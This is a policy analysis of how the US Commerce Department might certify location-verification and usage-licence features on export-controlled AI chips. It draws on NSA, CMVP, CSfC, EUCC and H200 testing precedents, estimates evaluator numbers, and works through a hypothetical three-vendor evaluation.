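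The public record is fuller for the Joint Tactical Radio System, which the Defense Department began in 1997 to replace hundreds of incompatible radio types. Nextgov's *Defense radio program not fully tested, GAO reports* (2008) attributes the program's delays to missing security certifications and immature technology. GAO (2006) had called the NSA's process for certifying the radios lengthy and still evolving.

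Work on the radio for ground vehicles started in 2002. The Office of the Secretary of Defense later decided that the radio had to operate in a network open to many more users, and the NSA found that the existing design was not secure enough for such a network. The programme had to redesign the hardware, at considerable cost.

The NSA certified the vehicle radio on 23 March 2012, according to JPEO JTRS's *The First JTRS Wideband Networking Waveform (WNW)-capable Radio System* (2012), about ten years after development began. The Defense Department had already terminated the programme in October 2011, five months after the Army declared a critical cost overrun, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The programme formally ended on 31 March 2012, according to Defense Daily.

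Ten years is an unfair measure of how long certification takes, because GAO also blamed an aggressive schedule and unstable requirements, and DOT&E still considered the hardware and software immature in 2011. But the redesign shows how expensive a late security requirement can be, and an AI chip maker facing one would have to manufacture new silicon. Commerce would do better to settle its requirements before vendors complete a design, and to apply any later changes to the next generation of chips.

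NSA officials concluded from their experience with the vehicle radio that developers should consider security requirements early. The agency assigned each part of the radio programme a representative who attended design reviews and weekly calls. Such early involvement probably prevents some redesigns, but it occupies experts for years before there is a device to test.

The evidence that slow certification delayed military GPS receivers is weak, although they are sometimes cited as another example of it. GAO's *GPS Modernization* found that operational testing of new receiver cards slipped by 11 to 41 months between January 2017 and June 2020, and attributed the delays to trouble developing the cards' hardware and software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* mentions that the receiver programme obtained a security certificate but reports no delay in getting it. In 2024 GAO found that the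 first cards were approaching their final tests "after years of delay" and that newly discovered deficiencies threatened the schedule again.

The GPS programme did run into a different government limit that could affect AI chips. Defense Department policy requires custom military chips to come from accredited suppliers, which must protect the chips from tampering throughout production. GlobalFoundries was the only manufacturer accredited for the technologies in the first generation of receiver cards. No accredited supplier could design and produce the more advanced chips planned for the next generation. A similar rule for AI accelerators would exclude nearly all of them, because most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan. Commerce would need to inspect how the factories there load keys into the chips, without requiring the whole factory to meet military rules.

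### The queue at the CMVP

Laboratory testing for FIPS 140-3 can take a few months, after which the vendor waits for the CMVP to review the report. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* (2024) put this wait at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. The CMVP offered two-year interim certificates for modules submitted before 2024. Lawlor reported in October 2025 that this had not shortened the process significantly.

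The CMVP had 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and, by Lawlor's estimate, about 15 staff. It had issued only seven certificates in August and September. At that pace it would have needed more than five years to clear the list, even without new submissions.

The position was much better a year later. NIST listed 182 modules on 24 November 2026:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| In review | 72 |
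| Comments with the laboratory | 50 |
| Comments with the CMVP | 20 |
| Awaiting resubmission | 15 |
| Awaiting review | 12 |
| Final steps | 3 |
| Awaiting payment of NIST's fee | 2 |
| Not displayed publicly | 8 |

Eight of the 12 modules awaiting review had entered that stage within the previous four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been there for 11 to 15 months. NIST does not explain the delay, and it may not be the CMVP's fault, because a review cannot start until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee. All 72 modules in review had entered that stage since the end of July. The two-year queue estimate dates from 2024 and was out of date by late 2026.

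The CMVP also seems to have sped up, judging by its certificate numbers. Amazon's Nitro module received number 5310 in early June 2026, and the laboratory atsec dates number 5445 to 28 July. If the CMVP numbers certificates in order, it issued about 135 in under eight weeks. At that rate, by Little's law, a module would spend an average of about ten weeks on a list of 182. The pace may have been unusual, because all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard were due to expire on 22 September, and the CMVP had good reason to issue their replacements before then.

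More staff probably did not cause the improvement. Lawlor described a growing programme with shrinking resources, and there is no public sign of a hiring surge since. Automation probably did not cause most of it either. NIST has been developing a system that accepts test evidence in a standard format and checks it against the rules, but atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) shows that in April 2026 NIST was still presenting its plan for adopting the system.

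The best explanation is that the CMVP began reviewing some modules less closely. Lawlor reported a plan to expedite reviews, with a narrower focus for simple cases such as Level 1 software, and to clear the queue by mid-2026. The timing fits, but the CMVP has not published figures that separate this effect from the others.

Lighter review makes sense for a new version of a familiar software library, but it would be a poor way to save time on governance features, because this review is the government's main check on a laboratory that the vendor pays. A new security design in an AI chip would also be a complex case, so its vendor should not expect waits as short as those for Level 1 software today.

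### How many evaluators AI chips would need

Nobody has published the inputs for a reliable estimate, but a rough calculation shows which of them matter most. The values below are assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New designs needing evaluation each year | 25 | Several vendors, each exporting a few designs |
| Work per design | 4 person-years | Somewhat more than the fee for an EAL4 evaluation would buy |
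| Share of evaluators' time spent on evaluations | 70% | The rest goes on leave, training and research into new attacks |

The second value, four person-years, is the least certain. If a person-year cost $200,000, the EAL4 fees of $300,000 to $750,000 would pay for about 1.5 to 3.75 person-years. But those fees are about twenty years old and were mostly for evaluating software, which did not require physical examination under a microscope, so four person-years could easily be too low for an attack on a modern chip.

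The number of evaluators needed is np/u, where n is the number of designs, p is the person-years each one takes and u is the share of productive time. With n = 25, p = 4 and u = 0.7, that is about 143 people. This is more than nine times Lawlor's estimate of the CMVP's staff, and the work requires rarer skills than reviewing reports. The NSA might have enough people, since its security organisation employed about 2,000 people in 2000, but it would have to take many of its best evaluators away from military equipment.

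Vendors could reduce the work by using the same security block, unchanged, in several chips. A block might contain the signing key, the usage counter and the circuit that checks licences. If 25 designs shared five blocks, and evaluators had to examine only the blocks, 29 people would be enough.

That is too optimistic, because a sound block can still fail in a badly designed chip. The accelerator might keep running when the block signals it to stop, or a debugging port might provide a way to bypass the block. If evaluators spent another half a person-year on each of the 25 chips, checking how it used its block, the total would rise to about 46 person-years.

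| Case | Person-years of work a year | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 designs, evaluated separately | 100 | 143 |
| Same, but 2 person-years each | 50 | 71 |
| Same, but 8 person-years each | 200 | 286 |
| 50 designs at 4 person-years each | 200 | 286 |
| 25 designs, but only 50% productive time | 100 | 200 |
| 5 shared blocks, with no check of each chip | 20 | 29 |
| 5 shared blocks, plus half a person-year for each chip | 32.5 | 46 |

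Sharing blocks reduces the number of evaluators needed by more than any plausible improvement in productivity would. Even if evaluators spent 90% of their time on evaluations, examining 25 designs separately would still require 111 people. But a flaw in a shared block affects every chip that uses it, as happened to Infineon's customers when researchers broke its key-generation software. Some of the time saved should go into a second, independent attack on each block. At another four person-years per block, this would bring the total to 75 evaluators, still about half the number needed for separate evaluations.

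Firmware updates would add to the work. Suppose that chips last five years, so that 125 designs are in service, and that each design gets four updates a year. If an evaluator needs two weeks to examine an update, the 500 updates take 20 person-years, with 50 working weeks in a year. That requires another 29 people, as many as evaluating the shared blocks. Under NIAP's maintenance programme, a vendor could ask for validation of only the changes in a new version. Commerce could allow the same, and vendors could reduce the work further by keeping the governance feature's firmware separate from the rest, so that most updates did not change it.

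Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including equipment, 143 evaluators would cost about $57 million a year, or $2.3 million per design. A vendor that sells 100,000 chips of one design would pay $23 per chip. A start-up that sells 2,000 would pay more than $1,100 per chip, so a flat fee would favour large companies. Shared blocks would help small vendors most, because they could buy a certified block and pay to evaluate only how their chip uses it.

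Delay could cost a vendor far more than the evaluation. For a design with $2 billion of export sales a year, a one-month delay postpones about $167 million of sales, more than 70 times the evaluation cost. The vendor would gladly pay for extra evaluators, but it would also press hard for an early verdict, which is a good reason for the authority to collect the money and assign the evaluators itself.

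### Keeping up with yearly chip releases

More evaluators can handle more designs at once, but each design may still take a long time. If 25 designs arrive each year and each evaluation takes two years, Little's law gives 25 × 2 = 50 designs in process. With 143 evaluators, each design would have a team of about three. Halving the time to one year would halve the number in process to 25 and allow teams of about six, with the same total work. But doubling a team does not always double its speed, because some attacks have to be done in sequence. An evaluator cannot try to fault a licence check with a laser until someone has found the right circuit.

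Leading AI chip makers now aim to release a new generation about once a year. If a two-year evaluation starts when a chip goes on sale, two newer generations will be on the market by the time the chip receives a certificate. If the rule forbids exports until then, chip makers will always be offering foreign customers chips that are two generations old. If it allows exports during the evaluation, hundreds of thousands of chips may be abroad before evaluators find a flaw that only new silicon can fix.

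Starting earlier avoids much of this problem. The vendor could submit a security block while designing the rest of the chip, and evaluators could test the block on a small trial chip. Once the complete chip was ready, they would only have to check how it used the block. If that took three months, about six designs would be at this stage at any time (25 × 0.25). The vendor could use the same block for several generations of chips. If each of the five blocks lasted three years, evaluators would have to examine fewer than two new ones a year.

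A shortage of evaluators would gradually undo these savings. Suppose the authority can complete 20 evaluations a year but receives 25 designs. The backlog grows by five designs a year, so after three years 15 designs are waiting, and a vendor that joins the queue waits nine months (15/20 of a year) before anyone starts on its chip. NIAP's list grew in much this way between 2002 and 2006. An authority should therefore publish every month how many designs are waiting and how long each has waited, as the CMVP does for modules, so that Congress and vendors can see a shortage before it delays exports.

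Hiring would have to start well before the first chips arrive, because NIAP's validators needed one to two years of training. If the Chip Security Act became law in late December 2026 and Commerce started training people in January 2027, the trainees would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. The first assessment of enhanced mechanisms would be due in December 2028. People learning to attack chips may need longer than the validators, who mainly checked other people's work, so experienced staff from the NSA, the national laboratories or commercial laboratories would have to do most of the first evaluations.

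## Dividing the work between government and laboratories

Because so few people can attack a modern chip, the Commerce Department would have to decide which work needs government experts and which it can leave to laboratories. The NSA has faced a similar choice with encryptors. Alongside Type 1 certification, it runs Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), a programme that protects classified data with two layers of laboratory-tested commercial products. Agency policy makes CSfC the first option to consider, and Type 1 equipment remains available for needs that CSfC cannot meet.

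### Two commercial layers under CSfC

Under CSfC, the NSA's experts concentrate on the design of the whole system. They write "capability packages", which are designs that name no vendor, and test each one before publishing it. The four packages cover mobile devices, campus wireless networks, links between sites, and stored data. In the design for links between sites, an inner gateway encrypts the traffic and an outer gateway encrypts it again. An eavesdropper on the network between the sites has to defeat the outer layer before reaching the inner one.

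Laboratories test the gateways. According to NSA's answers to common questions about CSfC, a vendor builds its product to the relevant protection profile, has an accredited laboratory evaluate it, and signs an agreement with the agency. Some products must also meet requirements that the profile leaves optional, so a NIAP certificate does not guarantee a place on the CSfC list. A NIAP evaluation can now take less than 90 days and must finish within 180, much less time than vendors reported in the 2000s. In its overview of the programme, NSA says customers can field a complete system in "months, not years".

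The two layers have to be independent. If each layer has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If there is also a 2% chance that both layers contain the same flawed software library, the chance that both fail rises to about 3% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), most of it due to the shared library.

The NSA originally required the two products to come from different manufacturers. It now also accepts two products from one manufacturer if their code is significantly different. The manufacturer has to document what the products share, including hardware, software libraries and development teams, and show that buying both from one company adds no supply-chain risk. The NSA decides whether the evidence is good enough.

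The customer then assembles the system, often with help from a company on the NSA's list of integrators, and registers it with the agency. Registration lasts a year. To renew it, the customer must meet the current version of the capability package and replace any product that the NSA has dropped from its list of approved products.

Responsibility for the remaining risk is also divided. The Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems accepts the risk inherent in the published design. The customer's authorising official is responsible for ensuring that the installed system follows that design and continues to do so. For example, the customer's official is responsible if the outer gateway fails because someone configured it badly, but the government is responsible for weaknesses in the design itself.

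### Layers that the attacker owns

Commerce could build two layers into location verification. The accelerator and a separate security chip would each hold a key, and the server would accept a location reply only if both had signed it, so the accelerator's holder would need both keys to forge a reply.

Two layers would help less than the calculation for encryptors suggests. An eavesdropper gets one chance at whatever equipment a customer has installed, so the protection depends on the probability that both layers have a flaw. A state with a warehouse of chips can work on both layers at the same time until it finds an attack on each, and its total cost is then the sum of the two. If extracting one key costs $5,000 per chip and extracting the other costs $8,000, the state pays $13,000 per chip. That is better protection than either layer alone, but not a hundredfold improvement.

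The second layer is most valuable if someone finds a software flaw that exposes every key in the first. The cost of defeating the first layer on each additional chip would then fall to almost nothing, but the holder would still have to pay $8,000 per chip to get past the second. With only one layer, the same flaw would let holders bypass the restrictions on every chip in the product line.

Layers also have to fail independently. In a usage licence, two checks might control the same signal that enables the accelerator, so the holder could bypass both by forcing that signal. Evaluators should therefore start with whatever the layers have in common.

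CSfC's existing parts would not suit this job. According to NSA, the design for stored data does not protect the integrity of a device outside an approved user's control, and each customer must define when a device counts as "lost". A diverted AI chip is outside that control from the start, so it would count as lost. Commerce could copy the arrangement, in which the government writes one design and laboratories test the parts, but it would need new protection profiles that treat the chip's holder as the attacker.

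### Public authorities in Europe

In the EU's certification scheme, EUCC, the national authority has a larger role at the higher assurance level. Private certification bodies can issue certificates at the "substantial" level, as European Accreditation's *The European Cybersecurity Certification Framework* (2024) notes. At the "high" level, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets only the national authority issue certificates, unless the authority approves each one in advance or delegates the task.

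The authority can also decide how evaluators will attack an unfamiliar product. EUCC offers its two top grades of vulnerability analysis mainly for smartcards and tamper-resistant boxes, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) allows them for other products in two cases. In the first, a protection profile for the product category requires those grades and appears on the scheme's official list. The second is an exception for a product unlikely to get either an agreed evaluation method or a listed profile soon. The certification body justifies the exception and proposes a method, which the authority can approve or amend. Nobody may issue a certificate until the authority has decided.

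Commerce would need a similar power over attack plans, because there is no standard method for testing a whole accelerator. This power could prevent a vendor and its laboratory from agreeing on an easy set of attacks. However, approving a good plan does not ensure the laboratory carries it out well.

Two smaller EUCC rules would also be useful. When a certified chip goes into a larger product, the laboratory that tested the chip must share relevant findings with the laboratory testing the product. The vendor must also promise that the units it sells are "strictly identical" to the one evaluators examined.

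Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies commercial products under Common Criteria, but a product needs a separate BSI approval before it can be used to protect German classified information. The approval process normally begins with a request from a public body that needs the product. The BSI can use laboratory results but makes the decision itself. For the lowest classification level, it has offered a faster procedure to manufacturers whose development processes it has already examined.

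The German arrangement also shows that a government can evaluate security products without assigning the work to an intelligence agency. The BSI reports to the interior ministry and is separate from Germany's foreign intelligence service, though it grew out of that service's cipher office. The BSI has less reason than the NSA to keep a flaw secret, and probably knows less about how other states attack equipment.

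### The H200 testing rule

The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China already gives private laboratories a role in AI chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). An exporter that wants case-by-case review instead of a presumed refusal must have a private laboratory test at least a sample of every shipment before it leaves the United States.

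The laboratory confirms that four figures are no higher than the exporter stated: processing performance, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. It must not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the sale except its fee. But the exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, so this is still the vendor-paid model.

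The bureau can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". Every exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. This is a stronger sanction than FIPS 140-3 laboratories face in practice, because it also gives exporters a reason to avoid a laboratory with a doubtful reputation. But laboratories need no accreditation, so the bureau may know little about their competence until something goes wrong.

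In a January press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing as verifying a chip's "performance and security". The rule doesn't support the claim about security, because it requires no tamper testing or attempted attacks. It does refer to the "technical capabilities and functions" in the export application, so if an exporter described location verification there, the laboratory would have to confirm through conformance testing that the chip had it.

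Even a performance limit may need adversarial testing. An exporter could use firmware to slow a chip enough to meet the limit. The laboratory would measure the reduced speed and pass the chip, and the buyer could later install firmware that restores the full speed. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to find out how fast the chip could run after a determined buyer had modified it.

The testing condition still appears to be in force. On 19 November 2026 a new rule tightened controls on remote access to AI chips, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list H200 testing among the main changes. The test may now apply to few chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China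 despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

The regulator may be under pressure to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Neither document shows that anyone has interfered with a laboratory's findings, but a certification scheme run by the bureau would need protection from the officials above it as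 well as from vendors.

### What proposals for AI chips say about testing

Researchers have written much more about how governance features could work than about who should test them. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and other RAND researchers proposed features, including an offline usage licence, that could exempt chips from some export restrictions. An exemption would be very valuable to a vendor, which is a good reason not to let the vendor choose who tests its features.

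Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security in the same year, matched the protection a chip needs to how hostile its holder is likely to be. They recommended a working group led by NIST to get governance features into export-controlled chips. NIST has the experience to write a standard and oversee laboratories, but it would have to look elsewhere for people to attack the chips. O'Gara and colleagues set the most demanding goal, protection against attackers up to state level, which implies testers with similar skills.

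Congress and industry are also arguing over claims that an independent test could settle. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Foster admits that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Even a vendor that can build location verification may be unable to protect it from a state.

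Foster also plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they connect. A usage licence may therefore need certification sooner than one would expect from the Chip Security Act alone.

### A procedure for a mixed scheme

The procedure that follows is a recommendation based on how the existing schemes have worked. No government has adopted it, and its thresholds are judgements that better evidence could change.

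Commerce should begin by writing one protection profile for all vendors. The profile should define the attacker as someone who owns the chips permanently and can destroy many of them. It should also require every vendor to submit the keys, the usage counter, the licence check, the circuit that stops the chip, the debugging ports, and the firmware that connects them. A separate claim should cover outsiders who try to use the feature against an honest holder.

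A public body should approve this profile. EUCC's rules also call for this because a profile serves as the benchmark for all the certificates that follow, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov. Commerce should also finish the profile before vendors finish their designs.

It should then sort the features by what a defeat would cost. Let G be what the holder gains by defeating the feature on one chip. The attack is not worthwhile if

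F/N + v > G

where F/N is each chip's share of the cost of finding the attack and v is the cost of repeating it. For a state with many chips F/N is small, so a regulator should require v alone to exceed G. Money is an imperfect measure, because a state with no other source of chips may pay almost any price. Commerce should therefore set a minimum time per chip as well. If an attack takes a skilled technician two days, freeing 100,000 chips takes 200,000 working days, or 800 technicians for a year.

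Laboratories can do the conformance testing, review the firmware, and check how each chip uses its security block. Vendors would pay a fee into a central pool, and Commerce would assign the laboratories and pay them from that pool, as the researchers did with Gujarat's auditors. A vendor could object to a laboratory only for a stated conflict of interest, such as the laboratory's work for a competitor.

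Government attack teams should concentrate on two jobs. The first is to attack every shared security block, because a flaw there affects the most chips. A commercial laboratory with experience at AVA_VAN.5 should attack the same block separately. The government teams' second job is to buy finished chips on the open market, without telling the vendor, and check that they match the certified design. These checks would extend the Defense Department's practice of confirming anti-tamper protection before export.

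The teams must report every flaw to Commerce, which would pass it to the vendor within a fixed time. If the NSA could not accept that rule, Commerce should use experts from the national laboratories, even if they know fewer secret techniques.

Finally, Commerce should publish what fails a product before any evaluation starts. Reasonable grounds would be:

- an attack that costs the holder less than G per chip or takes less than the minimum time
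- an attack that works through software alone
- a secret shared by many chips, whose discovery would defeat them all
- a vendor's failure to supply the promised documents or samples

A vendor could fix a firmware flaw within, say, 60 days and have the laboratory check the fix. A flaw in silicon would end new exports of that design under the certificate. Only the Secretary of Commerce should be able to grant an exception, in writing and with notice to Congress. Delays cost vendors so much that officials will come under pressure to reinterpret any rule they can change after seeing the result.

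### Two features from three vendors

Suppose three vendors each submit two accelerator designs. Vendor A builds its security block into both of its designs. Vendors B and C buy the same separate security chip from a supplier. Evaluators therefore have two security components and six accelerator designs to examine. The costs and results below are invented to show how the procedure works.

An accelerator costs $30,000, and the holder's cheapest alternative for the same computing power costs $60,000. Someone who defeats location verification and diverts the chip gains $30,000, so the threshold for the location feature is $30,000. The usage licence limits the holder to a quarter of the chip's capacity. Removing that limit releases the other three quarters, worth $45,000, so the threshold for the licence feature is higher.

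The government team and the commercial laboratory attack the two blocks. Every method they find for reading the location key from Vendor A's block destroys the accelerator, which leaves the holder with a key for a chip that no longer works. They can extract the key from the separate security chip for $2,000. The holder could then leave a computer with the copied key at the approved address and run the accelerator in another country.

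Vendor B fails for that reason. Its accelerator already contains a second key, so the vendor changes the firmware to make the accelerator sign each location reply too. The cheapest attack on both keys that leaves the accelerator working now costs $35,000, and the location feature passes. Vendor C had used both keys from the start, but the laboratory checking its designs finds a debugging port that lets software read the accelerator's key. After Vendor C permanently disables the port in the factory, the cheapest attack costs $40,000.

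The licence is harder to protect. A $200 circuit can disturb the voltage on Vendor A's accelerator and make it skip the licence check, and only new silicon will fix that. In Vendor B's and Vendor C's products, the accelerator and the security chip both check the licence, but the attacks that expose the accelerators' keys also let the holder turn off both checks.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
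|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification (threshold $30,000) | Passes, because reading the key destroys the accelerator | Fails at $2,000, then passes at $35,000 | Fails at $2,000, then passes at $40,000 |
| Usage licence (threshold $45,000) | Fails at $200 | Fails at $35,000 | Fails at $40,000 |

All three vendors receive a certificate for location verification but not for the usage licence. The same $35,000 attack is acceptable for location verification but not for the usage licence, because the holder gains more from removing the usage limit than from defeating location verification.

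Commerce could change the licence terms instead of the chips. If the licence allowed half the chip's capacity, removing the limit would be worth only $30,000, and Vendors B and C would pass. The control would also achieve less, since every honest holder could do twice as much work. The certificate would have to state which licence terms the evaluators assumed, so that nobody later tightened the limit on a chip that could not enforce it.

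A margin of $5,000 is thin. The TEE.fail attack cost less than 1/170 of an earlier estimate for similar equipment. If the estimate for Vendor B's chips were too high by a similar factor, defeating them would cost about $200 each. Evaluators should carry out the cheapest attack on several chips, record the parts and hours it took, and look for a cheaper version every year.

If attacking a block takes four person-years, the government team needs eight person-years for the two blocks, or about 11 people if 30% of their time is set aside for other work. The laboratories need another eight person-years for their separate attacks and three to check the six designs. Buying and examining market samples would add to the government's share.

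### Signs that the scheme is failing

Chips recovered in the wrong country would be the best evidence that location verification has failed. If customs officers recover 50 diverted accelerators and the records show that all 50 were still responding from their approved addresses, then someone has defeated the location verification, even if it was certified.

Commerce would need surprise inspections to get such evidence. The Chip Security Act offers on-site audits as one of several options. Rehman criticises the Act for describing them only as "periodic", because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. Inspectors who choose their own dates could compare the chips in the building with that day's location records.

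Other signs would appear inside the scheme. If every product passes and evaluators rarely report a serious flaw, the evaluators may not be trying hard, or vendors may have improved. Planting flaws in a test chip would help show which. If a commercial laboratory keeps finding flaws in shared blocks and the government team reports none, the team may lack the skill or may be withholding what it finds. If an outside researcher defeats a certified chip at a tenth of the certified cost, the estimate was wrong, and Commerce should recheck other certificates that relied on the same method.

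Exceptions deserve the closest scrutiny. An occasional one may be sensible, for instance when a vendor needs a few more weeks to finish a firmware fix, but frequent exceptions would suggest that the published grounds for failure no longer determine evaluation results.

### When one model would be enough

An all-government scheme would make sense if the industry settled on very few security blocks. With two blocks and a handful of designs a year, a government team could attack the blocks and check every design itself, without the expense of overseeing laboratories. An all-government scheme would also be better if a blind trial showed that government experts could attack leading-edge silicon and commercial laboratories could not. The authority would still need to be obliged to evaluate every vendor.

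The case for using only laboratories depends mainly on what the holder of the chips could do to them. If American chips went only to countries that admitted inspectors without notice, a holder could not quietly take apart thousands of them, and governance features would mostly have to stop smugglers. Laboratories assigned and paid by the regulator could certify that level of protection. Commerce might also have to rely on laboratories alone if important buyers refused any chip that an American government team had examined. It would then accept a greater risk that a state could defeat the feature in exchange for a certificate those buyers would trust.
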